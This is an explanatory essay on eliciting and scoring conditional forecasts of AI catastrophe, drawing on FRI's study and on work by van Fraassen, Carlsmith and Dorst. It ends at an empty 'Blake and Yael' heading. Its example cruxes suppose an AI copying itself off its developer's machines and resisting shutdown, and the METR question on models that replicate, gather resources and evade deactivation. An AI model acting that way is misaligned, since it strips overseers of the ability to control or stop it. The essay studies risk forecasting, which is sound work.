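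> Suppose it is January 1, 2031. You learn that before the end of 2030, an AI system copied itself, without being told to, onto computers outside its developer's control and kept running there for at least a week while the developer tried to stop it. The developer has published a report confirming this. You know nothing else about the intervening years. Considering everything this suggests about the world, in how many out of 100,000 such futures does AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?

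The question about the other outcome must suppose that no developer has published such a report. If the researcher instead wrote that AI systems had stayed under control, she would leave out the futures in which one escaped and no developer reported it.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that precise wording won't remove the problem, since even a confirmed week-long escape could be more or less alarming. Before forecasters give a number, it helps to have them describe the most likely way for the question to resolve "yes". If two forecasters describe very different events, the researcher can split the question and ask both of them about each event.

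### Ten minutes or an hour

FRI asked some questions twice. Participants spent about ten minutes on the short version and about an hour on the long one. One of these questions concerned "escalating warning shots", meaning two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The medians were:

| | Chance of the warning shots | Chance of catastrophe if they happen |
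|---|---|---|
| Worried group, ten minutes | 9% | 37% |
| Worried group, one hour | 5% | 17% |
| Skeptics, ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Skeptics, one hour | 0.25% | 1.3% |

The worried group's median forecast for the catastrophe had been 25% at the start of the study, so the warning shots would have been among the most alarming events for this group in the short version but reassuring in the long version. The same event alarmed the skeptics about four times as much when they had more time. In the long version, individual answers in the worried group ranged from 6% to 90%.

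The comparison can't establish that ten-minute forecasts are worthless and hour-long ones are sound, because FRI also wrote fuller criteria for the long version and asked it later, after more discussion and more news about AI. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer, and it can change sharply when a few others move from one side of it to the other. The range from 6% to 90% matters more than either median. People whose answers are that far apart disagree about whether two AI disasters would frighten the world into acting or show that it can't.

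Expected updates have to be calculated for each person first and summarized afterwards, because group medians can be misleading. In the long version, the worried group's median was 17% if the warning shots happened and 23.4% if they didn't, both below the 25% at which the group began. No single forecaster can coherently expect to become less worried whatever happens, but medians can show this pattern because they come from different people.

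A researcher can find out how much response time matters by randomly splitting a group in half, giving both halves the same wording and allowing one half longer to answer. When that is impractical, she can at least ask whether the event would make forecasters more worried, less worried or neither before asking for the size of the update. If a forecaster changes direction between the short version and the long one, the size of either update isn't very informative.

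### Writing down very small probabilities

Many skeptics put the risk so low that an ordinary response form can't record their updates. If the form accepts only whole percentages, a forecaster who would go from 0.1% to 0.4% has to enter zero both times, and the researcher will think the crux doesn't matter to that forecaster. Forms that accept decimals have other problems. One skeptic's first forecast appears in FRI's table as 0.0000001%. The forecaster later explained that they had entered one in ten million instead of one in a million because of a typo. But 0.0000001% is one in a billion. The same digits mean one in ten million only without the percent sign, so someone probably overlooked it. Another skeptic reported "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and then, with very little logic by their own account, removed one, which made their forecast ten times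 higher.

The choice of scale affects how easily people can see what they are claiming. Here are two updates, one by a skeptic and one by a worried forecaster, in three forms:

| | Skeptic | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | from 0.1% to 1% | from 25% to 40% |
| Odds against | from 999 to 1, to 99 to 1 | from 3 to 1, to 1.5 to 1 |
| Frequency | from 100 to 1,000 in 100,000 | from 25,000 to 40,000 in 100,000 |

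Percentages are familiar and work well between about 5% and 95%. But they make the skeptic's update look trivial, at 0.9 points against the worried forecaster's 15, although the skeptic now thinks the catastrophe ten times as likely. Odds show the strength of the evidence best. The skeptic's odds rose by a factor of ten and the worried forecaster's by a factor of two, so the skeptic treats the event as much stronger evidence. Odds also avoid impossible answers. If a forecaster at 25% says that an event would make catastrophe "five times as likely", she implies a probability above 100%, but if she multiplies her odds by five, she gets 62.5%. However, many people rarely use odds outside betting, and they can easily confuse the odds for an event with the odds against it.

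Frequencies are probably the best default for this work. People can count futures without knowing any formula, and the four answers are easy to compare if every question uses the same denominator. When the denominators differ, as in "one in 400" and "one in 1,000", readers have to remember that the larger number is the smaller risk. The denominator also has to be large enough for the most skeptical person in the group, and even 100,000 would have been too small for a few of FRI's participants. The form can show the percentage and the odds next to the count, so that a forecaster who is off by a factor of ten is more likely to notice.

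No scale can help forecasters report an opinion they don't have. One skeptic who had forecast 0.2% worked through a chain of separate questions about AI risk and got about a hundredth of that, a gap the skeptic attributed partly to a dislike of writing 0%. With a gap that large between methods, a difference between 0.1% and 0.12% in the same person's conditional forecasts means nothing. Everyone in a study should also see the same scale and the same examples of rare events, because FRI's list of rare events lowered the public's estimates so much.

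### Imagining evidence and seeing it

All of these questions require people to react to something that hasn't happened. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tested whether people do this as well as they react to real evidence. In their task, a computer randomly picks one of two bags, A and B, which hold blue and orange balls in known proportions, and draws a ball from it. The participant then estimates the probability that the ball came from each bag. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the correct answer.

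The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

- In the first, participants saw the ball and then gave their estimate.
- In the second, they gave an estimate before seeing the ball, supposing that it was one particular color, which the computer chose at random.
- In the third, they also answered before seeing the ball, but gave estimates for both colors on the same screen.

The difference between the first two versions measures the effect of having to imagine the evidence, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of being able to compare the possible outcomes. The analysis covers 450 people in Britain, 150 per version, who each did ten rounds with different mixtures of balls.

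People who saw the ball missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average. Compared with them, people who imagined one color missed by 4 points more, and people who considered both colors missed by 2.4 points more. The overall difference between the two imagined versions could have been due to chance (p = .12).

Most of the error came from people updating too little. Aina and colleagues measured this with an exponent on the likelihood ratio, the probability of drawing that color from one bag divided by the probability of drawing it from the other. An exponent of 1 is correct, and a lower one means that people treat the evidence as weaker than it is. The exponent was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who imagined both colors and 0.63 for those who imagined one. If a blue ball is four times as likely to come from bag A, the correct probability for bag A is 80%,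 but an exponent of 0.76 would give 74% and 0.63 would give about 71%. Only the difference between seeing the ball and imagining one color was statistically significant.

Imagining a single outcome also made people less consistent. The researchers combined answers from matching rounds to check whether someone had updated in the same direction for both colors, as if a blue ball and an orange ball were both evidence for bag A. This happened in 14% of cases when people imagined one color, 8% when they imagined both, and 6% when they saw the ball. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result, since people spent about as long on one imagined color (31 seconds) as on a real ball (27 seconds) and found it harder.

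Before collecting the data, the researchers surveyed 38 academic economists about what they expected. Of these, 61% expected no difference in accuracy between seeing the ball and considering both colors in advance, and 37% expected that considering both would make people more accurate. Only one correctly expected that it would make people less accurate.

FRI's procedure most resembles the version that did worst, since its forecasters imagined the crux happening and did not give a number for the case where it didn't. This is a reason to ask both questions on one screen, but it is weaker than it seems, because seeing both colors canceled the harm from imagining only when blue was as good a sign of bag A as orange was of bag B. Seeing both made no difference when one color was much stronger evidence than the other, partly because some people treated this lopsided evidence as if it were balanced.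 In 14% of the pairs of answers about lopsided bags, they gave nearly the same probability for A after blue as for B after orange.

One outcome of an AI crux is usually much more likely than the other. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, gives the crux a 10% chance of happening, and would go up to 20% if it did. To be consistent, she should go down to only 8.9% if it didn't, but she may be tempted to answer 0%, matching ten points up with ten points down. A form that shows both outcomes should therefore also show their probabilities, so that she can see she would be setting the risk to zero in a case she considers 90% likely. The participants in the experiment also underreacted more to the stronger of two unequal signals, which was always the rarer one. If forecasters do the same with AI, their answers will understate the effect of unlikely, dramatic events most of all.

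The sizes of these errors don't apply to AI risk. The participants knew what was in the bags and started from even chances, so their errors came from combining numbers they had already been given. A forecaster thinking about AI in 2031 also has to supply the numbers, often starting from a probability of one in a thousand. There would be no basis for correcting her answers by subtracting 4 points or raising a likelihood ratio to some power. The experiment does give a reason to record what she says beforehand and ask her again once the event has happened.

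## Checking the answers against conservation of expected evidence

Alice's fourth answer follows from the other three. Every future in which AI causes a catastrophe either includes the crux or doesn't, so her probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Alice gives the crux a 35% chance of happening, and the catastrophe a 28% chance if it does, so futures with the crux account for 9.8 points of her overall 20% chance of catastrophe. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% of futures without the crux, so her chance of catastrophe in those futures should be 10.2 divided by 65, or 15.7%.

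Under conservation of expected evidence, today's probability equals the average of one's possible later probabilities, each weighted by its chance. Alice has a 35% chance of going up by 8 points and a 65% chance of going down by 4.3 points. Multiplying each chance by its move gives 2.8 points in both cases, so the rise and the fall cancel and her expected net change is zero. Her expected update ignores direction, so it is the sum of the two amounts, 5.6 points. In FRI's scoring, that puts the crux level with some of the worried group's best cruxes.

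A forecaster can coherently say that her estimate will probably rise, as long as the less likely fall would be correspondingly larger. Pascal, a worried participant in FRI's 2023 study, started at 9%. Pascal gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software that was better than the AI itself at writing AI software. Pascal's estimate would rise to 10% if that happened and fall to 6% if it didn't. The 75% chance of rising one point offsets the 25% chance of falling three.

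A forecaster's estimates are inconsistent if both of her conditional estimates are on the same side of her current one. Suppose Alice had said 28% if the crux happens and 22% if it doesn't. She would become more worried either way, and the weighted average is 24.1%, so she has no reason to stay at 20% until she learns whether the crux happens.

### How likely a low estimate is to rise

The rule also limits how likely a skeptic can think it is that she will become much more worried. Suppose her estimate is 0.1%, and call her chance of later being at 1% or more *r*. Those futures contribute at least *r* × 1% to the average of her later estimates. The remaining futures can't contribute less than zero, and the whole average has to be 0.1%. So *r* can't be more than 10%. The same reasoning gives the other limits in this table:

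| Estimate today | Highest chance of reaching 1% | Highest chance of reaching 10% | Highest chance of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | already there | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | already there | 50% | 10% |

These limits hold for any mixture of evidence, not only a single crux. In practice, a forecaster should usually stay well below them. The skeptic can have a 10% chance of reaching 1% only if her estimate would fall to zero in all other cases. If it would only halve, to 0.05%, her chance of reaching 1% can't exceed about 5%.

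Rosenberg and colleagues give this limit as one reason no question resolving by 2030 explained much of the disagreement in their study. The median skeptic was at about 0.1%, so skeptics could not coherently expect to move far. A worried forecaster has much more room to move down. If she is at 25%, she could give up to a 79% chance of later being at 5% or lower, because her probability of no catastrophe would only have to rise from 75% to 95%.

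### The skeptic who added a zero

One skeptic in the study noticed a violation of the rule without using a formula. Their initial forecast was 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. On a call, they asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change their forecast. They guessed about 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. It then occurred to them that the forecast might be too low, so they raised it tenfold, to one in ten million.

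Raising it was reasonable, but nothing in the skeptic's reasoning gives a factor of ten. Suppose half of the possible futures would leave the skeptic at the original figure. A tenfold increase is then correct only if the other half would take them to 19 times that figure, since the average of 1 and 19 is 10. If alarming events would instead have taken them to one in a thousand, today's estimate should be about one in 2,000, which is 50,000 times the original. The skeptic did not say how far the forecast would rise. They later removed another zero and finished at one in a million. (FRI's table labels that last change a downward update, but the figures went up.)

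The skeptic could also have kept the original forecast and concluded that seven uneventful years would be good news. Part of the risk in any forecast with a deadline disappears as the deadline approaches, which is easy to overlook because an uneventful year doesn't feel like evidence. A forecaster in 2023 who spread the risk evenly over the 77 years to 2100 should lower her estimate by about an eleventh after seven safe years. Even so, with a 50% chance that events would push the estimate up, the skeptic could have expected it to double at most in that case. Anyone who sees the same chance of a larger rise has to raise the estimate now.

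### Predicting somebody else's change of mind

Conservation of expected evidence applies to a forecaster's predictions about her own beliefs. But she can coherently predict that someone else will become more worried, because she may think that person is mistaken.

One of FRI's questions asked whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030. In 2022 that median was 0.38%. A single person with that forecast could coherently give at most a 7.6% chance of later reaching 5%. The skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters themselves, gave a median chance of 5%, which is within the limit. The worried group gave 30%, which was also coherent because they expected events to show the superforecasters that 0.38% was too low.

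The same arithmetic shows how much one side should expect the other to move. A skeptic with that group's median answers starts at 0.1%, gives a 1% chance that METR or a similar body will find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, and would go up to 1% if it did. Without such a finding, the skeptic would go down to 0.091%, so the expected change is zero. A worried forecaster who gives the finding a 25% chance, her group's median, should expect the skeptic to end up at about 0.32% on average, more than three times the current estimate.

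FRI made a similar calculation for every question, combining the skeptics' conditional estimates with the worried group's probabilities of the events. The METR question rose from eighth to second among those expected to inform the skeptics. FRI suggests that when the two rankings differ greatly, one side could bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects. However, participants did not predict the other side's updates themselves. FRI assumed that the worried group would believe what the skeptics said they would do after each event.

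The exception is somebody whose judgment the forecaster would adopt. If a patient trusts her doctor completely, and expects the doctor to think tomorrow that she is probably ill, she should think so today. Likewise, a skeptic who would accept whatever the superforecasters conclude in 2030 should raise her own estimate now if she expects their average estimate to rise.

### FRI's check of 647 sets of answers

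FRI checked 647 sets of answers from participants for coherence and asked them to revise any set that implied an impossible P(U|not C). Six sets remained impossible because the participant declined to revise or gave new answers with the same problem. Another seven implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux didn't happen. Those values are possible, but FRI thought them so implausible that the answers were probably mistakes. It dropped all 13 sets, or 2% of the total.

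FRI acknowledged that even random answers would sometimes form a coherent set, but thought that 2% was consistent with competent people making a few honest mistakes. However, the check could not detect most mistakes. Because FRI had inferred P(U|not C) from the equation, every set satisfied the equation automatically, and a set could fail only if the inferred number was below 0% or above 100%. If all three answers were chosen at random between 0% and 100%, half of the sets would pass.

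The check was much easier for worried forecasters to pass than for skeptics. A worried forecaster at 25% who gives a crux a 20% chance can give any answer from 0% to 100% for P(U|C) and still pass. A skeptic at 0.1% who gives a crux a 5% chance fails if she answers above 2%. The skeptics' good results are therefore more informative than the worried group's, but FRI doesn't report the failures separately for each group. It also doesn't report how many sets of answers were impossible before participants revised them, which would better measure how hard they found the task.

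Four of the 13 dropped sets came from the question about superforecasters changing their minds, and no other question lost more than two. People could easily answer this question inconsistently. For example, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% might give a 5% chance that the superforecasters reach 5%, and say she would then adopt their forecast. Each answer sounds modest, but together they imply a risk of at least 0.25%, which contradicts her 0.1%.

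Such exclusions can also affect which questions seem informative. A forecaster at 1% who gives a crux a 10% chance and says 10% for P(U|C) implies that there is no risk unless the crux happens. FRI would have dropped her answers. If she had said 9.9%, the implied risk without the crux would have been about 0.01%, and FRI would have kept her answers as a very large update. She may have chosen 10% only because she prefers round numbers. It would be better to show her the implied risk and ask whether she means it.

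The forecaster must give all four numbers for this to test coherence. If Alice answered the fourth question herself and said 18% instead of 15.7%, her conditional answers would imply a P(U) of 21.5%, not 20%. A gap that small could come from rounding. If the implied figure were 40%, at least one answer would have to be wrong, though not necessarily the last. Four coherent answers could still all be bad forecasts.

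### Why group medians can break the rule

The worried group's medians for "Evidence of misalignment", the ten-minute version of the METR question, look as impossible as its medians for the warning shots. They were 20% if the finding was made and 12% if it wasn't. Weighted by the group's median probability of 40% for the finding, those figures average 15.2%, well below the group's initial 25%.

This can happen even when everybody's answers are coherent. Here are three imaginary forecasters who all give a crux a 50% chance:

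| | P(U) today | P(U) if the crux happens | P(U) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The first three rows satisfy the rule, but the bottom row doesn't. The crux matters a great deal to two of the three forecasters, who disagree about what it means. Someone who saw only the medians would conclude that the crux makes no difference and that the group expects its risk estimate to fall by two thirds whatever happens.

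Missing answers can cause a similar problem. For example, only nine of the 11 skeptics answered the question about alignment researchers changing their minds, so medians for different questions may come from different sets of people. Using means instead of medians can still break the rule if forecasters give the crux different probabilities.

To get coherent figures for a group, a researcher can multiply each person's P(C) by their P(U|C), which gives the probability that both happen. The researcher then averages these products and divides the result by the average P(C). The same method works for the case where the crux doesn't happen. One very worried person can dominate these averages, so the researcher should also publish the individual answers.

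### When future opinions deserve trust

The rule relates probabilities that a forecaster holds today. Using it to predict her future opinions also requires assuming that she expects to respond sensibly to what she learns. Alice's 28% is her estimate today of the risk in futures where the crux happens. Under that assumption, it is also her best guess of what she will think after the crux happens. She will have learned many other things by then, so her actual estimate could be well above or below 28%, but the possibilities should average 28% if she is coherent.

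In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general principle of this kind, which he called Reflection. If a person knows that her probability for something will be 40% next year, it should be 40% today. If she doesn't know what it will be, her probability today should be the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Van Fraassen supported this with a betting argument. Suppose U is a serious AI accident, and a forecaster gives it a 10% probability today but is certain she will give it 20% next year. She would be willing to sell a ticket today for $10 that pays $100 if the accident happens, and to buy it back next year for $20. She would lose $10 whether or not the accident happened, and the person trading with her wouldn't need to know anything she doesn't.

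David Christensen objected in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) that someone could profit in the same way from a married couple who disagree, by buying from one and selling to the other, even if neither spouse was irrational. He also imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows she is about to take it shouldn't start believing now that she will be able to fly. In William Talbott's more ordinary example from the same year, a person who has just eaten spaghetti is certain of it, but in a year will have forgotten and will estimate the probability from how often they eat spaghetti. That later estimate gives them no reason to doubt now that they ate it.

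These examples don't refute the rule for someone who expects to learn only true things, forget nothing important and interpret the news as she would today. But they mean that a forecaster who predicts a change in her opinion should say why. If she expects to be more worried in 2030 because AI will probably have done something dangerous, she should be more worried now, but she needn't be if her only reason is that all her colleagues will be frightened.

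These cases can be hard to tell apart. One of FRI's skeptics doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher, and called this the wisdom of crowds. Those higher forecasts were evidence if the other people knew something the skeptic didn't, but not if they were only repeating one another.

### Carlsmith on worry that people can see coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applies this reasoning to a pattern he noticed when new AI models came out. People try a system such as GPT-4, find it more impressive than earlier ones and become much more worried about AI catastrophe. That makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so quickly, or if they learned something else they hadn't expected, such as that experts were signing letters of warning and quitting their jobs. But if they already expected systems like this to arrive and to frighten them, they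 should have been more worried beforehand. Carlsmith advises imagining how worried we will be when we can see advanced AI up close, and worrying accordingly now.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will do most office work better than people, and admits that seeing this happen would probably raise her estimate to 10%. Her estimate today should then be at least 5%, even if the risk would be zero without such AI. She can resolve the conflict by raising her estimate, by deciding that such AI is less likely than she thought, or by concluding that it would be less alarming than she thought. Carlsmith's argument rules out keeping all three opinions but doesn't determine which one she should change.

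Carlsmith draws partly on his own experience. He had long accepted in the abstract that AI might become very capable, but seeing newer systems made the danger feel more real. Whether such a gap between considered belief and feeling calls for a higher estimate depends on which is the better guide to the risk. A lifelike demonstration may make somebody take seriously an argument she had understood but ignored. It may also frighten her because a machine that talks like a person is unsettling, even if she has learned nothing new about the risk. In the second case, her future fear is more like the effect of Christensen's drug, and expecting it gives her no reason to raise her estimate now.

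Changes of mind can also look predictable in hindsight when they weren't. If thousands of people became more worried after GPT-4, that doesn't prove they had violated conservation of expected evidence, because they were all reacting to the same event, which each could have considered unlikely beforehand. Those who became less worried may also have been less likely to write about it. Evidence that people can foresee their own changes of mind has to come from predictions they made in advance, or from long records of real updates in which one change helps to predict the next.

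### Dorst's case for predictable changes of mind

Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that even a rational person who trusts her future self can sometimes predict which way her opinion will move. This can happen when evidence is ambiguous, which for Dorst means that a person can't be sure what opinion it supports.

His main example is a word puzzle. A fair coin decides whether a string of letters and blanks, such as GA_D_N, can be completed into an English word. The solver has a few seconds to look. If she finds a word (here, GARDEN), she knows the string can be completed. If she doesn't, either there is no word or she missed it, and she may have a vague sense that the string looks promising.

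An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a predictable shift. Suppose she finds half of the words that exist. She then has a 25% chance of finding a word, a 25% chance of missing one and a 50% chance of seeing a string with no solution. If she found nothing and considered only that, she would put the chance of a word at one third. Her average estimate after looking would be 50%, the same as before.

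But suppose her vague impressions support an estimate of two thirds when she has missed a word and one third when there is none. Her average estimate is then 58%. She can predict this rise before she sees the string, but she should still start at 50% because the coin is fair. She also can't avoid the shift by checking which estimate her impressions support, because if she could tell for certain, she would know whether there was a word.

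Looking still makes her more accurate. A standard way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if there is a word and 0 if there isn't, so lower scores are better. If she stays at 50%, her average score is 0.25. It falls to 0.17 if she considers only whether she found a word, and to 0.08 if she also uses her impressions. So by her own estimates, she does best with the method that predictably raises her probability.

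Dorst tested this by telling some people that heads meant there was a word and others that tails meant there was one. As they worked through the puzzles, the groups' average confidence that the coin had landed heads diverged. He suggests that something similar happens when people look for flaws in arguments, because finding a flaw is clear evidence but failing to find one is ambiguous. Two people who each look harder for flaws in the other side's arguments may therefore come to disagree more, and may be able to predict this, without either being irrational.

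Some philosophers would reject the model because they think a rational person can always tell what her evidence supports. Bernhard Salow argued in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018) that if she can't, she could arrange an investigation so that she expects to end up believing something flattering. That looks like self-deception, and Salow takes it as a reason to deny that evidence can be unclear in this way. In Dorst's defense, the solver in the puzzle expects to become more accurate, whereas people who fish for compliments usually don't.

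A less charitable explanation of the experiment is that people may lower their confidence too little when they find nothing. If a solver underreacted as much as the people in Aina and colleagues' study who saw a real ball, she would go down to 37% instead of 33% after finding nothing, and her average estimate would rise to about 53% even without ambiguous impressions. Dorst compared the puzzles against clearer evidence to address this concern, but people may underreact more to a failed search than to a ball from an urn.

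Something similar could happen with a crux about AI. A confirmed escape by an AI system would be fairly clear evidence. A decade without one would be harder to interpret, because an escape might have gone unnoticed. If Dorst is right, a forecaster might reasonably expect some drift in her opinion over that decade, so a researcher shouldn't treat every predicted drift as a mistake. But his argument is about opinions that change over time, and it doesn't justify inconsistent answers given on the same day. If the four answers Alice gives today don't fit together, she has to change at least one of them.

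## Calculating how much a question would move one forecaster or two

The simplest score for a crux is the expected update in percentage points, which is about 5.6 for Alice's crux. Anyone can work this out on paper, and the result is in the same unit as the forecast.

However, percentage points make changes in very low estimates look trivial. Rosenberg and colleagues consider a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant in many cases than one from 15% to 18%, even though the second is thirty times as large in points. Many of their participants gave very low forecasts, so FRI used a score based on logarithms, called value of information (VOI).

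### Alice's value of information

VOI builds on the log score, a standard way of grading forecasts. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so a perfect score is zero. If Alice stays at 20% and the catastrophe happens, she scores log 0.2, or −0.70. If it doesn't happen, she scores log 0.8, or −0.10. These logarithms are to base 10, which matches FRI's published figures.

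Alice can't know which score she will get, but she can work out what to expect. A 20% chance of −0.70 and an 80% chance of −0.10 average −0.217. Without the minus sign, this expected penalty is the entropy of her forecast, a measure of how uncertain she is. Entropy is highest at 50%, where it is 0.301, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. VOI is the amount by which she expects her entropy to fall when she learns whether the crux happened:

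H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))

Alice's numbers are:

| | Chance | P(U) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| If the crux happens | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| If it doesn't | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

The weighted average of the last two entropies is 0.2128, which is 0.0045 below today's. This difference is the VOI Rosenberg and colleagues report for her.

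If the crux happens, Alice becomes less certain, because her forecast moves from 20% to 28%, which is closer to 50%. She has still learned something. VOI averages over both outcomes, and a coherent forecaster's average entropy can't rise.

The appendix to FRI's report describes the same score using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the improvement in log score that a forecaster would expect from replacing an old probability *q* with a new probability *p*, if *p* is right:

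D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For Alice, D is 0.0080 for the move from 20% to 28% and 0.0027 for the move to 15.7%. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045 again.

The two methods agree only when the forecaster's answers are coherent. If Alice had answered the fourth question herself and said 18%, the divergence method would give 0.0032 and the entropy method would give −0.0059, as if learning the answer would leave her knowing less. The Forecasting Research Institute's software package for these scores, *voivod*, has one function for researchers who asked for three numbers and another for those who asked for all four.

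VOI also shrinks faster than the size of the updates. If Alice's crux moved her forecast half as far in each direction, to 24% or 17.8%, her expected update would halve to 2.8 points, but her VOI would fall by about three quarters, to 0.0011. A question with a hundredth of another question's VOI may therefore still move the same forecaster about a tenth as far.

### Percent of maximum

No crux could give Alice more information about U than the answer to U itself. Rosenberg and colleagues compare learning that answer to consulting a crystal ball that the forecaster believes never fails. Learning the answer would reduce her entropy to zero, so the highest VOI any question could have for her is her current entropy, 0.2173. Her crux has a VOI of 0.0045, which is 2.08% of that maximum, a share called the percent of maximum (POM).

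The maximum depends heavily on the forecaster's starting probability. A forecaster at 0.1% has a one-in-1,000 chance of the crystal ball showing a catastrophe, which would improve her log score by 3. In the other 999 cases, it would confirm her expectation and improve the score by only 0.0004, so her average gain is 0.0034. A forecaster at 25% has a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.60 and a three-in-four chance of gaining 0.12, an average of 0.24. That is about 71 times as high, so a mediocre question for the forecaster at 25% can easily have a higher VOI than the best possible question for the one at 0.1%.

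Logarithms alone therefore don't solve the problem that led FRI to use them. The divergence is 0.00017 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and 0.00146 for a rise from 15% to 18%. The second is still almost nine times as large, though in percentage points it is thirty times as large. The order reverses only when each divergence is divided by that forecaster's maximum, which gives 4.9% for the rise to 0.2% and 0.8% for the rise to 18%.

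McCaslin and colleagues developed POM only after collecting their forecasts. They found that it captured a question's informativeness better than VOI did, and they considered VOI hard to interpret by itself. POM also makes averages across a mixed group more useful, because an average of raw VOI would mostly reflect the worried members, whose scores can be much higher.

The scores can rank the same cruxes in very different orders. This table compares Alice with two of FRI's illustrative forecasters and with the superforecaster from the *Conditional Trees* study who would have gone from 0.1% to 10% if AI shut many people out of money or voting:

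| Forecaster and current estimate | P(C) | P(U) if C happens, and if not | Expected update | VOI | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster, 25% | 20% | 6.2%, 29.7% | 7.5 points | 0.0127 | 5.2% |
| Alice, 20% | 35% | 28%, 15.7% | 5.6 points | 0.0045 | 2.1% |
| Skeptic, 1% | 20% | 3.37%, 0.41% | 0.9 points | 0.0023 | 9.5% |
| Superforecaster, 0.1% | 0.5% | 10%, 0.05% | 0.1 points | 0.0009 | 25% |

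The superforecaster's crux ranks last by expected update or VOI but first, by a wide margin, by POM. Both rankings are correct, because learning the answer would settle a quarter of the superforecaster's own uncertainty but would probably leave the estimate near 0.05%, a change the worried forecaster would hardly notice. POM is the better score for finding which questions matter to each person, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer would bring their estimates closer together.

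### Rankings for a single forecaster

POM can't reorder one person's cruxes, since it divides them all by the same maximum. But the choice between percentage points and logarithms can. Consider again the forecaster at 1% who has two candidate cruxes, one an astonishing event with a one-in-a-thousand chance and the other an event with even odds:

| Crux | P(U) if it happens | P(U) if it doesn't | Expected update | VOI |
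|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-thousand event | 50% | 0.95% | 0.1 points | 0.00071 |
| Even-odds event | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0.00057 |

The even-odds event has five times the expected update, but the astonishing event has the higher VOI because divergence grows much faster than the distance in points. A jump from 1% to 50% is 98 times as big as a rise from 1% to 1.5%, but its divergence is almost 1,500 times as large. Grading forecasts by squared error, as in Dorst's word puzzle, would favor the astonishing event even more, by nearly ten to one.

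So red flags do better under FRI's score than the expected update in points suggests. That makes sense for someone who cares most about being warned. In this example, the astonishing event would raise her estimate to 50%, but it would happen in one in 20 of the futures that end in catastrophe and give her no warning in the other 19.

However, if the forecaster had put the astonishing event's chance at one in 2,000, its VOI would be 0.00035 and it would rank second. Before spending money on a question because of its VOI, a researcher should check whether a similar change in the least certain answer would alter the ranking.

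Summarizing a group's results can change the ranking of questions again. One FRI question asked whether the United States and China would both belong to an intergovernmental body for AI safety standards by 2030. For the worried group, it ranked 20th of 37 by median VOI but seventh by median POM. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a question's median VOI and median POM don't necessarily come from the same forecaster.

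### Value of discrimination

VOI describes one forecaster at a time. Two people could both learn a lot from a question and still disagree as much as before, or more. Value of discrimination (VOD) compares their current disagreement with their expected disagreement once they know the answer.

FRI measures disagreement with log scores too. It takes what one forecaster would gain by adopting the other's probability if the other were right, works out the same gain the other way round, and adds the two. The sum simplifies to the gap between the probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. For probabilities *a* and *b*:

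Disagreement = (a − b) × log[(a/(1 − a)) ÷ (b/(1 − b))]

The two forecasters usually give the crux different chances, so FRI combines these into one probability, *w*. The score is then

VOD = disagreement now − w × disagreement if C − (1 − w) × disagreement if not C

FRI calls a question a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, meaning the forecasters should end up closer together, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative, meaning they should end up further apart. The highest possible VOD is their whole current disagreement, so the POM for a pair is the share of that disagreement that the question would remove.

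Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an almost perfect convergent crux. One forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused "transformative" economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. They disagree about extinction only because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Their disagreement is 0.71 today. It would fall to zero if the growth happened and to about 0.005 if it didn't, so the crux would remove 99.3% of the disagreement.

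### The ARC Evals question

The strongest crux shared by FRI's skeptics and worried participants, the METR question, is nothing like as good. FRI calls it "ARC Evals", METR's former name. The full version asks whether METR, or a project with similar objectives, will conclude by December 31, 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models have three abilities:

- They can devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, meaning detailed and workable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human help.
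- They can effectively acquire the physical, digital or other resources that they need to operate and replicate.
- They can successfully evade being deactivated "in the wild", meaning that they can resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The models must show these abilities in real-world conditions or close simulations. Credible evidence of the conclusion could come from a research paper, an official report or reliable news coverage. The evaluating project decides what counts as "effective". If several projects disagree, a panel of experts works out what most of them believe. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or a similar group decide whether a project's goals are close enough to METR's to count.

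The answer could be "no" either because the models lacked one of the abilities or because nobody ran a convincing enough test.

### Blake and Yael

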